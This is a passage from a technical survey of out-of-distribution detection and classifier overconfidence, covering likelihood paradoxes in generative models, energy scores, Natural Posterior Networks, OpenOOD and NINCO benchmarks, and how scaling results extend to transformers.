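| Ensemble | 0.964 | 0.671 |

Liu and colleagues normalised only one dense layer of BERT, near the output, because they found that the pretrained layers already preserved distances well enough. The improvement on BERT is therefore not evidence for the full distance bound.

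Changing the training data can improve the features at least as much as spectral normalization does. AugMix trains a network on randomly altered copies of its images. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC of the GP layer alone on SVHN from 0.964 to 0.978, and adding spectral normalization gave 0.976. On CIFAR-100, spectral normalization still appeared to help (0.870 with it, 0.855 without), though again by less than the uncertainty in the figures.

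In 2022, Postels and colleagues raised a different objection, that single-network methods of this kind detect OOD inputs well but are poorly calibrated under realistic changes to familiar inputs. On damaged CIFAR-100 images, however, SNGP had less than half the ensemble's calibration error. Its error on damaged CIFAR-10 images was slightly worse than the ensemble's, at 0.099 compared with 0.092. The objection is harder to dismiss for methods such as DDU, which use a density to measure uncertainty. The density must be converted into a probability to estimate how often the classifier will be right, and that conversion may itself fail when the inputs change.

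Recent work found only a limited benefit from the constraint. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) trained one small network on five CIFAR-10 classes, adding spectral normalization and then a residual connection while keeping the rest of the design fixed. With both, the AUROC of an ensemble of output layers rose from 0.544 to 0.628 on SVHN, which is still weak for far OOD inputs, and rose modestly on the five unseen classes. A score that uses no labels remained worse than chance on SVHN and only reached chance on the unseen classes (0.456 to 0.505). The paper concludes that this score depends on how good the features are on ordinary images, not on the constraint.

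Constraints can also be too tight. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) varied the lower and upper distance bounds, using CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, and found that overly tight bounds limited what the model could learn and made its uncertainty estimates worse. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that spectral normalization works only with residual layers and may still discard information about individual inputs. Its method, DDAR, relaxes the constraint and adds a distance-aware layer that works with other architectures.

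*Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) normalizes only a small Bayesian network on top of the features. This limits how much that network can stretch distances, but inputs that are far apart can still be mapped to similar features before they reach it. The normalization also divides the mean and standard deviation of the weights by the same number. In a single Gaussian output layer, this leaves the ratio of a logit's mean to its standard deviation unchanged, and that ratio determines the level at which confidence settles as inputs are scaled up.

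## Can a model of the data density flag strange inputs?

Detectors that work on a classifier's features can't recover information that the hidden layers have discarded. An older method, which Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994, works on the inputs themselves. It trains a second model to estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution, and ignores the classifier wherever that estimate is low. This became practical for images with deep generative models, which learn to produce new images like their training images. Several kinds can also compute a density, or probability per unit of volume, for any image. The logarithm of this density is the image's log-likelihood.

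### House numbers score higher than the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea mainly on Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers z = f(x). Training makes these lists resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of an image then follows from

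log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where p_z is the Gaussian density and the last term corrects for how much f stretches volume near x.

The table shows the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Training set | Its own test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |
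| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |

The CIFAR-10 gap adds up to about 3,300 bits over 3,072 pixel values, so the model gives an average house number a density about 2^3,300 times as high as an average CIFAR-10 photograph. House numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models changed almost nothing. Two other types of model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, failed in the same way. Images of a single colour got the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The effect works in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

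A likelihood threshold therefore flags the wrong images here. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) mixed CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, and the 150 with the lowest likelihood were all CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Why low variance raises the likelihood

Suppose a model has learned perfectly that each input consists of 3,072 independent values from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. An input whose values have variance v gets an average log-density of −v/2 per value, plus a constant. Inputs with variance 0.8 therefore score 0.1 higher per value than the training data, or 307 higher in total. The training data's total log-density has a standard deviation of only about 39, so nearly all of these unfamiliar inputs score higher than nearly all of the training data.

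Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN has less variance in all three colour channels (49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1, summed over pixel positions), so they describe it as one that "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They approximated the log-density by a quadratic around the mean and showed that, for flows that stretch volume equally everywhere, the lower-variance set gets the higher likelihood whatever the weights. They call the approximation crude, but they used it to predict correctly that moving pixel values towards mid-grey would raise the likelihood of both sets.

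PixelCNN++ is a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) found that when it was trained on CIFAR-10, it predicted the pixels of SVHN's house-number images with less error than those of CIFAR-10 images.

This failure differs from the softmax's overconfidence on scaled inputs. In a flow that stretches volume equally everywhere, the latent vector z must grow without limit as the input x does, because the continuous inverse maps any bounded region of z to a bounded region of x. The density therefore falls to zero as x grows, so the model rejects a photograph whose pixel values are multiplied by 10,000, even though it accepts an image of a house number.

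### Three ways to repair the score

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that background statistics, such as large plain areas in an image, can dominate the likelihood. It therefore subtracts an input's log-likelihood under a background model from its log-likelihood under the main model. This likelihood ratio cancels out whatever raises the likelihood under both models. The method improved detection considerably on images and DNA sequences.

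Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compare the model with an ordinary compression program. Their score is the number of bits the model needs for an image minus the number the compressor needs, and a higher score means a stranger image. If the compressor needs 5 bits per value for a photograph and 3 for a house number, the Glow figures above give scores of −1.54 and −0.61, so the house number now looks stranger. They report results as good as or better than those of existing methods, with no parameters to tune.

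The third repair also rejects likelihoods that are too high. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is greatest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie about 55 from it, because so little volume is near the centre. Samples fall in the typical set, where the log-density is close to its average. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) tests whether the log-likelihood is close to that average. The test detects several of the difficult cases from 2018, but it can't separate two datasets whose likelihoods have the same distribution.

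*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) perturbs an input more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of training examples, which lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar inputs. These inputs still ranked as less likely than familiar ones when the flow received only meaningless noise in place of the image. The comparison with the stored examples must therefore account for most of the improvement, which raises doubts about what the density contributes.

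### Why even a perfect density gives no guarantee

These repairs could be temporary if better models eventually learned the true density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the true density would not settle the matter either, because it depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. If z = f(x) for an invertible function of one variable, then

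density of z = density of x / |f′(x)|

Stretching a region spreads the same probability over more space and lowers the density there. For example, let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that values near 0 are rare. Recording x² or x⁴ in place of x loses no information, but it changes the ranking:

| x | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
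| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

On the original scale, 0.1 looks the most unusual. On the x² scale every value looks equally normal, and on the x⁴ scale the order is reversed. The probability that x lies between 0.09 and 0.11 is 0.004 on all three scales. A typicality test also fails, because every log-density in the x² column equals the average.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give data points almost any density. With two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged, so learning features with a known distribution such as a Gaussian is not enough to make density a reliable way to flag strange inputs. Pixel values are also an arbitrary choice of coordinates, which depends on cameras, image processing and resizing.

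This argument does not apply to a ratio of two densities, such as CCU's ratio of two Gaussian mixtures, because the factor |f′(x)| appears in both and cancels. But a ratio requires choosing a second density, which amounts to guessing what the outliers will look like.

Researchers disagree about whether this explains the CIFAR-10 failure. If no SVHN image could ever come from the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would give all of them zero density in any coordinates, so the failure would be an estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. Their theorem shows that success isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that a better pixel model would fail on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

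Other evidence also suggests that fitting the data better need not improve detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example with familiar data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct model has an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly puts the mean at −3 fits the data much worse but has an AUROC of 0.921, because it does not penalise familiar values for being far below 0. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that, among flows trained on images, partly trained models usually detected outliers better than fully trained ones.

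### JEM: a density inside the classifier

Hybrid models learn the classes and the density together. One design puts a classifier on the output of a flow, but a flow can't discard any information about the image, and this lowers the classifier's accuracy. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) compared hybrids on CIFAR-10 and reported accuracies of 67.6% for one flow, Glow, and 70.3% for another, Residual Flow.

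Their own method, the Joint Energy-based Model (JEM), starts from an ordinary classifier. It defines the joint density of an input x and a class k as exp(z_k)/Z, where z_k is the logit and Z is an unknown constant that makes the total probability 1. Adding up the classes gives

p(x) = (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) / Z

The energy of x is minus the logarithm of the numerator of p(x). Dividing the joint density by p(x) cancels the normalizing constant Z and gives back the original softmax. Adding the same number to all the logits of a given input also leaves the softmax unchanged but alters p(x), and JEM uses this freedom to model the density.

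Training minimises the usual cross-entropy and raises the log-density of the training images. Raising the log-density requires samples from the model, because training must also raise the energy of images to which the model currently assigns high density. JEM produces these samples by changing noise or stored earlier samples in 20 small random steps that tend to increase the density. Each network took about 36 hours to train on one graphics card, and training regularly diverged, so Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart it with different settings. *JEM++* (2021) proposed changes to make training faster and more stable.

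JEM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for a standard Wide ResNet. The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10 models. CelebA contains photographs of faces.

| Score | Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Glow | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Density | JEM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Confidence | Wide ResNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Confidence | JEM | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
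| Steepness of density | Glow | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Steepness of density | JEM | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The scores in the last two rows are the negative length of the gradient of log p(x), on the reasoning that density changes little around a typical image. JEM's density detects strange inputs far better than Glow's, but JEM's classifier confidence does better still on all three sets. Learning a density helped mostly by improving the classifier's predictions on faces.

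### The energy score on a scaled input

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) applies the same formula to an already trained classifier. It scores an input by its negative energy, log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), and flags inputs with low scores. Salehi and colleagues note that the score needs no tuning and detects outliers better than softmax confidence. An optional fine-tuning step on auxiliary outliers raises their energy above a chosen margin.

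For an ordinary classifier, however, this score is not necessarily a density. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the score is close to that logit. Ulmer and Cinà showed that scaling up an input drives the logits of a ReLU network to plus or minus infinity. If the largest logit rises, so does the score, and the input appears more familiar.

Standard training makes a rise likely. The gradients of the cross-entropy with respect to the K logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the output layer's K weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks that sum towards zero. Once it is zero, the slopes of the K logits along any ray sum to zero, so the largest slope is positive unless they are all zero.

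In the two-class example from the start, the logits could be 0.2a − 0.5 and 0.5 − 0.2a. The energy score is then 0.81 at a = 5, 3.50 at a = 20 and 19.5 at a = 100. Subtracting 0.3a from both logits would leave every class probability unchanged and lower the score to −10.5 at a = 100, but the cross-entropy loss is the same for both versions, so training doesn't favor the second. This fits the tests of PreLoad, in which classifiers fine-tuned with the energy method mostly accepted heavily scaled noise.

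JEM has the same weakness if it uses ReLU units. Where the largest logit keeps rising, p(x) grows exponentially, and no finite Z can make the total probability 1. JEM's samplers start inside the pixel range, so training has little influence further out. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, argues that a related network reaches uniform confidence far from the data, but it assumes that the learned density falls there, which ReLU logits do not guarantee.

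### Natural Posterior Networks

A normalised density on the feature vector can provide the missing guarantee. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, train three parts together. An encoder maps the input to a short feature vector, a linear layer turns the features into class probabilities s_k, and a normalizing flow estimates the density of the features. Multiplying this density by a constant gives the evidence n, a number of imaginary observations supporting the prediction. The final probability of class k is

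(K · 1/K + n · s_k) / (K + n)

As in CCU and ProoD, this is a weighted average of the uniform prediction and the network's own prediction. The weights here are K and n. With ten classes and s_k = 0.99, the result is 0.901 for n = 90, 0.545 for n = 10 and 0.109 for n = 0.1. Unlike DDU, which also puts a density on the features, NatPN changes the class probabilities. It needs only one forward pass and no auxiliary outliers.

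As almost any input is scaled up without limit, the evidence with a ReLU encoder tends to zero, so confidence tends to 1/K. The theorem assumes that the encoder's matrix V has independent rows in every linear region and that the density has bounded derivatives. Bounded derivatives rule out densities with ever narrower spikes far away. Without such spikes, a density that stayed above some fixed positive value at infinitely many distant points would have infinite total probability.

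Charpentier and colleagues consider independent rows realistic for trained networks whose output is not constant. But the rows are dependent if any row is zero, as when a ReLU unit in the feature layer is off, or if a hidden layer has fewer active units than there are features. The conclusion only needs Vx to be nonzero in the final region, so it often still holds unless a whole hidden layer switches off along the ray.

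The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for CIFAR-10. "Unscaled images" have pixel values that were never rescaled to between 0 and 1, so these values are far larger than those in the training inputs. The first score is the entropy of the prediction. The second is the evidence, except for dropout and the ensemble, where it is the variance of their predictions.

| Method | Accuracy | SVHN, entropy | SVHN, second score | Unscaled images, entropy | Unscaled images, second score |
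|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 88.2% | 0.806 | 0.731 | 0.184 | 0.497 |
| Ensemble | 90.0% | 0.853 | 0.825 | 0.253 | 0.892 |
| NatPN | 87.9% | 0.823 | 0.778 | 0.937 | 0.949 |
| Ensemble of NatPNs | 89.2% | 0.857 | 0.832 | 0.873 | 0.989 |

NatPN does much better on the unscaled images, as the theorem suggests, but a single NatPN is worse than an ordinary ensemble on house numbers. Its features also keep only what the task requires, so Charpentier and colleagues say that a NatPN trained to classify shapes would probably miss a change of colour. When a genetic change is unlike those in training, *PRESCRIBE* uses the evidence to fall back on the state of an untreated cell. Filtering out its least reliable predictions improved accuracy by over 3% relative to comparable methods.

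### Diffusion models as detectors

Since 2023 much of the work on density-based detection has used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can also estimate a likelihood. They have the same bias, as *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found. An image's complexity strongly affects its likelihood, particularly the part from removing small amounts of noise. The paper's corrected likelihood ratio performed about as well as the best generative detectors of the time.

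Later detectors use other quantities from the model. *EigenScore* (2025) uses the covariance of the model's predictions and reports an AUROC up to 5% higher than the best earlier diffusion method on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. *DUO* (2026) raised the average AUROC over 12 pairs of datasets from EigenScore's 0.838 to 0.897. These results are respectable for detectors that don't need class labels, but an average over easy and difficult pairs is a poor measure of performance on near OOD inputs. A more powerful generator isn't enough by itself, since *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that a Diffusion Transformer can fail catastrophically at detection.

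A density model can also take the classifier's answer into account. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) trains a diffusion model on images together with their labels, then estimates the joint likelihood of a new image and the classifier's predicted label. In one test, the researchers left trucks out of the CIFAR-10 training data. The classifier was rarely overconfident about trucks, and when it was, the joint likelihood was much lower than for images that it classified correctly with confidence. The evidence is a small set of displayed examples, and leaving out one class is a narrow test.

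## Do the fixes help on inputs that resemble the training data?

Because pixel values are bounded, the scaling theorem has little bearing on an unfamiliar photograph. An image whose brightest value is 0.8 can be scaled by a factor of at most 1.25 and remain valid, so a remedy that takes effect only at a factor of 100 never affects it.

A near OOD image may also be as close to the training set as an ordinary test image. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so a CIFAR-100 photograph of a bus may be no farther from the CIFAR-10 training images than a new photograph of a truck. A score that measures only distance cannot separate two such images. The earlier results are consistent with this. ACET did not improve the CIFAR-10 network's detection of CIFAR-100 images, and DDU caught every heavily scaled input but did worse than PreLoad on ordinary ones.

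### How OpenOOD separates near from far

*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a shared benchmark, defined near OOD sets as those that differ from the training data only in meaning, and far OOD sets as those that also differ visibly in style. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as the near sets for CIFAR-10, and images of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as the far sets.

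ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for such a division, so they grouped the OOD test sets by how hard detectors found them, which makes near OOD harder by definition. The near sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO. The far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

Every method uses a ResNet-18 for the smaller tasks and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues tune each method on outliers whose categories do not appear in the test sets, which avoids the optimistic results that come from tuning on the test outliers. The main results do not include any classifiers designed to control confidence far from the training data, such as CCU, SNGP or PreLoad.

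### How the rankings change

The table gives AUROC from the 2023 paper for scores that need no retraining. The numbers in brackets are ranks among the 19 such scores with ImageNet-1K results. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy score, and ASH sets most features to zero and adjusts the rest.

| Score | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far |
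|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.760 (7) | 0.852 (15) | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.771 (3) | 0.876 (13) | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.770 (4) | 0.864 (14) | 0.898 | 0.922 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.711 (15) | 0.902 (7) | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| ViM | 0.721 (14) | 0.927 (3) | 0.887 | 0.935 |
| ReAct | 0.774 (2) | 0.937 (2) | 0.871 | 0.904 |
| ASH | 0.782 (1) | 0.957 (1) | 0.753 | 0.785 |

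On the far sets, 14 of the 18 alternatives beat plain confidence, and the largest improvement is 0.105. On the near sets, only six beat it, and the largest improvement is 0.022. Nearest neighbours and ViM are clearly better than confidence on the far sets but clearly worse on the near sets. Temperature scaling ranks third on the near sets even though it only delays asymptotic overconfidence, so performance on those sets evidently has little to do with how a method behaves arbitrarily far from the training data.

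The ranking also depends on the task. ASH has the best result in both ImageNet columns but does far worse than plain confidence on CIFAR-10, where nearest neighbours has the best near-OOD result of these scores.

Changing the training data helped more on near-OOD inputs than changing the score did. When Zhang and colleagues trained the ImageNet network with AugMix, ASH's near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.822, the highest in their study.

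### Test sets that contain familiar objects

Some of the apparent difficulty of near OOD detection comes from test sets that contain in-distribution images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet. They found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the sampled images for Places, 57.0% for Species, 41.6% for SSB-hard and 25.6% for Textures, but only 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for iNaturalist plants. Some whole categories overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other images include an ImageNet object incidentally, such as a zebra in a picture of stripes.

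Some benchmark images labelled as out-of-distribution contain objects from ImageNet classes, so the benchmark penalises detectors that recognise those objects. One image shows a pole, which is an ImageNet class, beside an empty desert road. A vision transformer recognised the pole and accepted the image, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and got credit for rejecting the image.

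SSB-hard is one of OpenOOD's two near sets for ImageNet. If 41.6% of its images show ImageNet objects, and a perfect detector scores them like any other ImageNet image, the detector's AUROC on SSB-hard would be only 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5, or about 0.79. The ordinary ResNet-50's AUROC of 0.721 is much closer to 0.79 than to 1.

NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") avoids the problem. Bitterwolf and his co-authors checked every image themselves and dropped any that might show a familiar object. The set's 5,879 images belong to 64 classes, which they chose to be varied and difficult. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes another hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

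Rankings changed again on NINCO. For one vision transformer, ViM was the best score on the older sets, but the Mahalanobis distance was best on NINCO, and the relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second. On a ResNet-50, only four of ten alternatives beat confidence, which accepted 72.4% of the NINCO images at the FPR95 threshold. The best alternative, which uses cosine similarity to the class averages, still accepted 62.1%.

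ReAct accepted 97.4% on this ResNet-50, although it was the second-best score on OpenOOD's near sets with another ResNet-50. OpenOOD also includes SSB-hard, and its network classifies 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80.4% for this one. A score that works well on one trained network may therefore fail on another with the same architecture.

Error rates can also be much higher than average for some classes of input. The best combination in the study, a pretrained transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, had an average FPR95 of 27.5%, but it accepted 84% of the donuts, 91% of the cat-faced spiders and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions.

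Detectors that do well on photographs can fail on very simple images. With a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every solid black, white or grey image, while plain confidence rejected them all. ViM and both versions of the Mahalanobis distance each failed more than one of the 17 synthetic tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. A camera fault or a covered lens could produce such images, so a detector with good near OOD results still needs a far OOD test.

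### Do detectors measure the right thing?

The fur seals illustrate an objection raised in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Detectors are meant to decide whether an input comes from a different distribution, but those that use a classifier's features or logits measure whether the features are atypical or the prediction is unconfident. If an unfamiliar input produces typical features and a confident prediction, no threshold can detect it, and the paper calls such errors irreducible.

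The paper gives two reasons why detectors based on feature distance can fail. One is that features learned from the known classes may not separate the unfamiliar ones. For example, a transformer trained on the larger 21,000-class ImageNet labelled 92% of the fur seals correctly, so the photographs contain the necessary information. But the 1,000-class task doesn't require a network to keep that information.

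The other cause is that the best measure of distance depends on the outliers, which are unknown in advance. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on familiar images, and the outliers differ only in having a mean of 3 on one feature. A score that uses only that feature has an AUROC of 0.983. The ordinary distance from the average has an AUROC of only about 0.67, because it counts all 100 features equally and random variation in the other 99 hides the difference. A score built for one kind of outlier may be useless for another.

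The objection is sound for a fixed classifier, but knowing whether an input comes from a different distribution doesn't quite tell users what they need either. Covariate shift changes the distribution too, and a classifier should still accept the shifted images. Zhang and colleagues test for this by counting damaged, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes as familiar. A detector that perfectly recognised any change of distribution would reject all of these images. On ImageNet-1K, most detectors' near AUROC fell by more than 0.10, and that of plain confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

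Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey that describes OOD inputs as those to which the model cannot generalise. Under that definition, the model's own features and confidence are relevant evidence, though the fur seal example shows that this evidence can be incomplete. The irreducible errors are also irreducible only for a particular set of features, so broader pretraining can reduce them, as it often did on NINCO.

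### Why predictions often drift towards a constant

A classifier's confidence often falls on strongly altered photographs even without a remedy, because of the drift that Kang and colleagues found. As inputs shifted further from the training data, the networks' predictions moved closer to the best constant prediction, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data. They measured this shift with a small auxiliary model trained to distinguish the shifted inputs from training inputs. Its average output is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when it separates them perfectly.

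Measurements inside networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 supported the explanation that the signal shrinks and the biases come to determine the output. With the signal at a late layer replaced by zeros, the remaining biases alone produced an output close to the best constant prediction.

The drift toward a constant prediction gives little protection on near OOD inputs, because it is weakest where the shift is small. The experiments changed only how the classes looked, so they provide no direct evidence about new classes. The constant prediction has low confidence only if the classes are balanced. If 95% of the training scans are healthy, a classifier that drifts fully to the constant will predict "healthy" with a confidence of 0.95 on a scan unlike any in its training data.

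The drift and the scaling theorem can both apply to the same network. The main theoretical result of Kang and colleagues concerns ReLU networks without biases, in which multiplying the input by a positive number a also multiplies the output by a. Suppose such a network has two classes and gives a familiar image a logit of 10, which means a confidence of 0.99995. It gives a heavily altered image of the same size a logit of 0.5, which means a confidence of 0.62. Multiplying the altered image by 20 raises its logit to 10 and its confidence to 0.99995. The drift makes the logit smaller and slows its growth as the input is scaled up, but unless the logit is zero, enough scaling still produces near certainty.

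Kang and colleagues suggest using the drift towards a constant prediction to make a system more cautious. They trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten balanced classes, the best constant prediction is (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so a network that drifts towards it declines. On four datasets, these networks declined more often as the inputs shifted further from the training data, and they received a higher reward than standard classifiers, which never declined. As an input is scaled up, though, a ReLU network's predicted reward for some class could still grow without limit and exceed the reward for declining.

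### When an input has no upper limit

Unlike pixel values, time has no fixed range. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) predicts whether a person is cognitively normal, is mildly impaired or has Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan and its date. It trains on scans from 2005 to 2008 and tests on scans of some participants in the same study from 2016 to 2025.

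Like Ulmer and Cinà, they prove that scaling a single input, in this case time, is enough to cause overconfidence. For a fixed scan, the first layer computes

(time weights) × t + [(scan weights) × scan + bias]

The part in square brackets does not change with t, so it acts as a bias. The rest is a ReLU network whose only input is time, and the scaling theorem applies to it, but the theorem's condition must hold for the time column of V alone. If time has no effect on the logits in the outermost region, the prediction settles at a constant even though the full rows of V differ. Ulmer and Cinà's stricter condition for a single growing coordinate rules this out.

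Hoffmann and Klein say that the limiting behaviour appears within a few years of the training period. They first tested this on simulated patients with a lesion of varying size and ten levels of severity. The training data covered April 2019 to June 2020, and the test data ran from the start of 2015 to the end of 2024. Accuracy fell from 78% to 14% outside the training period, where the ordinary network's calibration error was 0.64. In a plotted example, the network put nearly all its probability on one class.

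Average confidence can exceed accuracy, which was 14%, by at most the calibration error, so it was no higher than 0.78 across the whole test. This is below the limit but still a serious failure.

A Bayesian last layer reduced the calibration error to 0.39 and the Brier score from 1.44 to 1.15. This Brier score is still worse than the 0.90 from giving all ten classes equal probability.

For the real patients, Hoffmann and Klein compared a network that uses only the current scan and date with one that also uses the patient's earlier scans and diagnoses. The second network turns each earlier record into a set of output-layer weights and averages the sets. The table shows calibration error, with the Brier score in brackets. Predicting equal probabilities for the three classes would give a Brier score of 0.67.

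| Model | 2006–2008 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current scan only | 0.10 (0.62) | 0.52 (1.00) | 0.55 (1.16) |
| Current scan, Bayesian last layer | 0.10 (0.62) | 0.38 (0.78) | 0.34 (0.77) |
| With history | 0.10 (0.53) | 0.22 (0.44) | 0.28 (0.46) |
| With history, Bayesian last layer | 0.11 (0.53) | 0.18 (0.44) | 0.18 (0.47) |

The Bayesian last layer helps both networks and adds one or two seconds per patient, but the patient's history helps more. The evidence is limited, with 92 observations in the middle period and 11 in the last. Hoffmann and Klein also set the prior variance partly with data from outside the training period, so the test was not entirely independent.

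Good calibration here may not mean that the model tracks the disease. The networks with history had a macro-F1 score, which weights the three classes equally, of 27.10% for 2016–2022 and 25.93% for 2023–2025. A rule that assigned every observation to the same class would get these scores if it were right for 63 of the 92 observations in the first period and 7 of the 11 in the second, so the networks probably put almost all observations in one class. Hoffmann and Klein did not include a rule that always predicts the most common class in this comparison.

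Equal probabilities are not always the right prediction far from the training data. Rocha and colleagues tested models on a synthetic wave pattern that follows an exact rule. A model that recovered the rule could determine the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone. Ensembles were confidently wrong on those queries, and distance-based estimates assigned them the highest uncertainty.

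## Do the fixes carry over to large pretrained transformers?

Many current systems start from a large pretrained transformer instead of a small classifier trained from scratch. A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as image patches or tokens (words and parts of words), and processes each piece using information from the others. Developers pretrain the network on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it for a task.

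The scaling theorem does not apply directly to these models. They usually use smooth activations instead of ReLU and normalize the features just before the output layer. Language models also take their inputs from a finite vocabulary, so the inputs cannot be scaled.

### Smooth activations

GELU multiplies its input t by Φ(t), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Like a ReLU unit, a GELU unit grows on one side and is flat on the other, so one might expect the same of a whole GELU network. Yet nearly all the small GELU networks that Rocha and colleagues fitted to x² grew in both directions. The reason is that a unit with a positive input weight grows to the right, and one with a negative input weight grows to the left. The simplest such pair adds up to

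x · Φ(x) + (−x) · Φ(−x) = x · erf(x/√2)

The error function erf tends to 1 as x increases and to −1 as x decreases, so the sum approaches |x|. A network with 64 units had 34 positive input weights and 30 negative ones, which gave final slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. The only network that did not grow on both sides had no negative input weights.

The same reasoning extends the scaling theorem to GELU classifiers without normalization. If the input to a unit approaches au + c along a ray ax as a grows, where u and c are constants, the unit's output approaches au + c when u is positive, 0 when u is negative and a constant when u is zero. Layer by layer, every value in the network, including the logits, therefore approaches a straight line in a, with the same slope as in a ReLU network with the same weights. If one class's logit has the largest slope along a ray, confidence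 tends to 1 in both networks.

### What a final layer normalization does

Layer normalization takes a list of d numbers, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. The result has an average square of 1, so its length is √d whatever the input was. (Learned constants then rescale the entries, which changes the length but keeps it bounded.) If the feature vector φ comes out of such a layer, the lead of class k over class j satisfies

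(w_k − w_j) · φ + (b_k − b_j) ≤ ‖w_k − w_j‖ · √d + (b_k − b_j)

The right-hand side does not depend on the input, so layer normalization keeps the lead bounded, as Rashid and colleagues observed. They add that batch normalization bounds the logits only on the training set.

The bound is very loose. With 768 features, √d is 27.7. If two class vectors are a distance of 1 apart and the biases are equal, one class's logit can exceed the other's by up to 27.7, which puts the two-class confidence within about one part in a trillion of 1. To keep confidence below 0.9, the class vectors would have to be within 0.08 of each other. The bound gets looser as models get wider. With 4,096 features, the logit difference can reach 64.

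A lead of 27.7 requires the feature vector to point exactly along w_k − w_j. A vector in a random direction would typically give one class or the other a lead of about 1, and so a confidence of about 73%. However, a cosine of only 0.25 with w_k − w_j is enough for 99.9% confidence, and training encourages features to align with these differences. As with a cosine head, confidence on a scaled input levels off at a value that training does not control.

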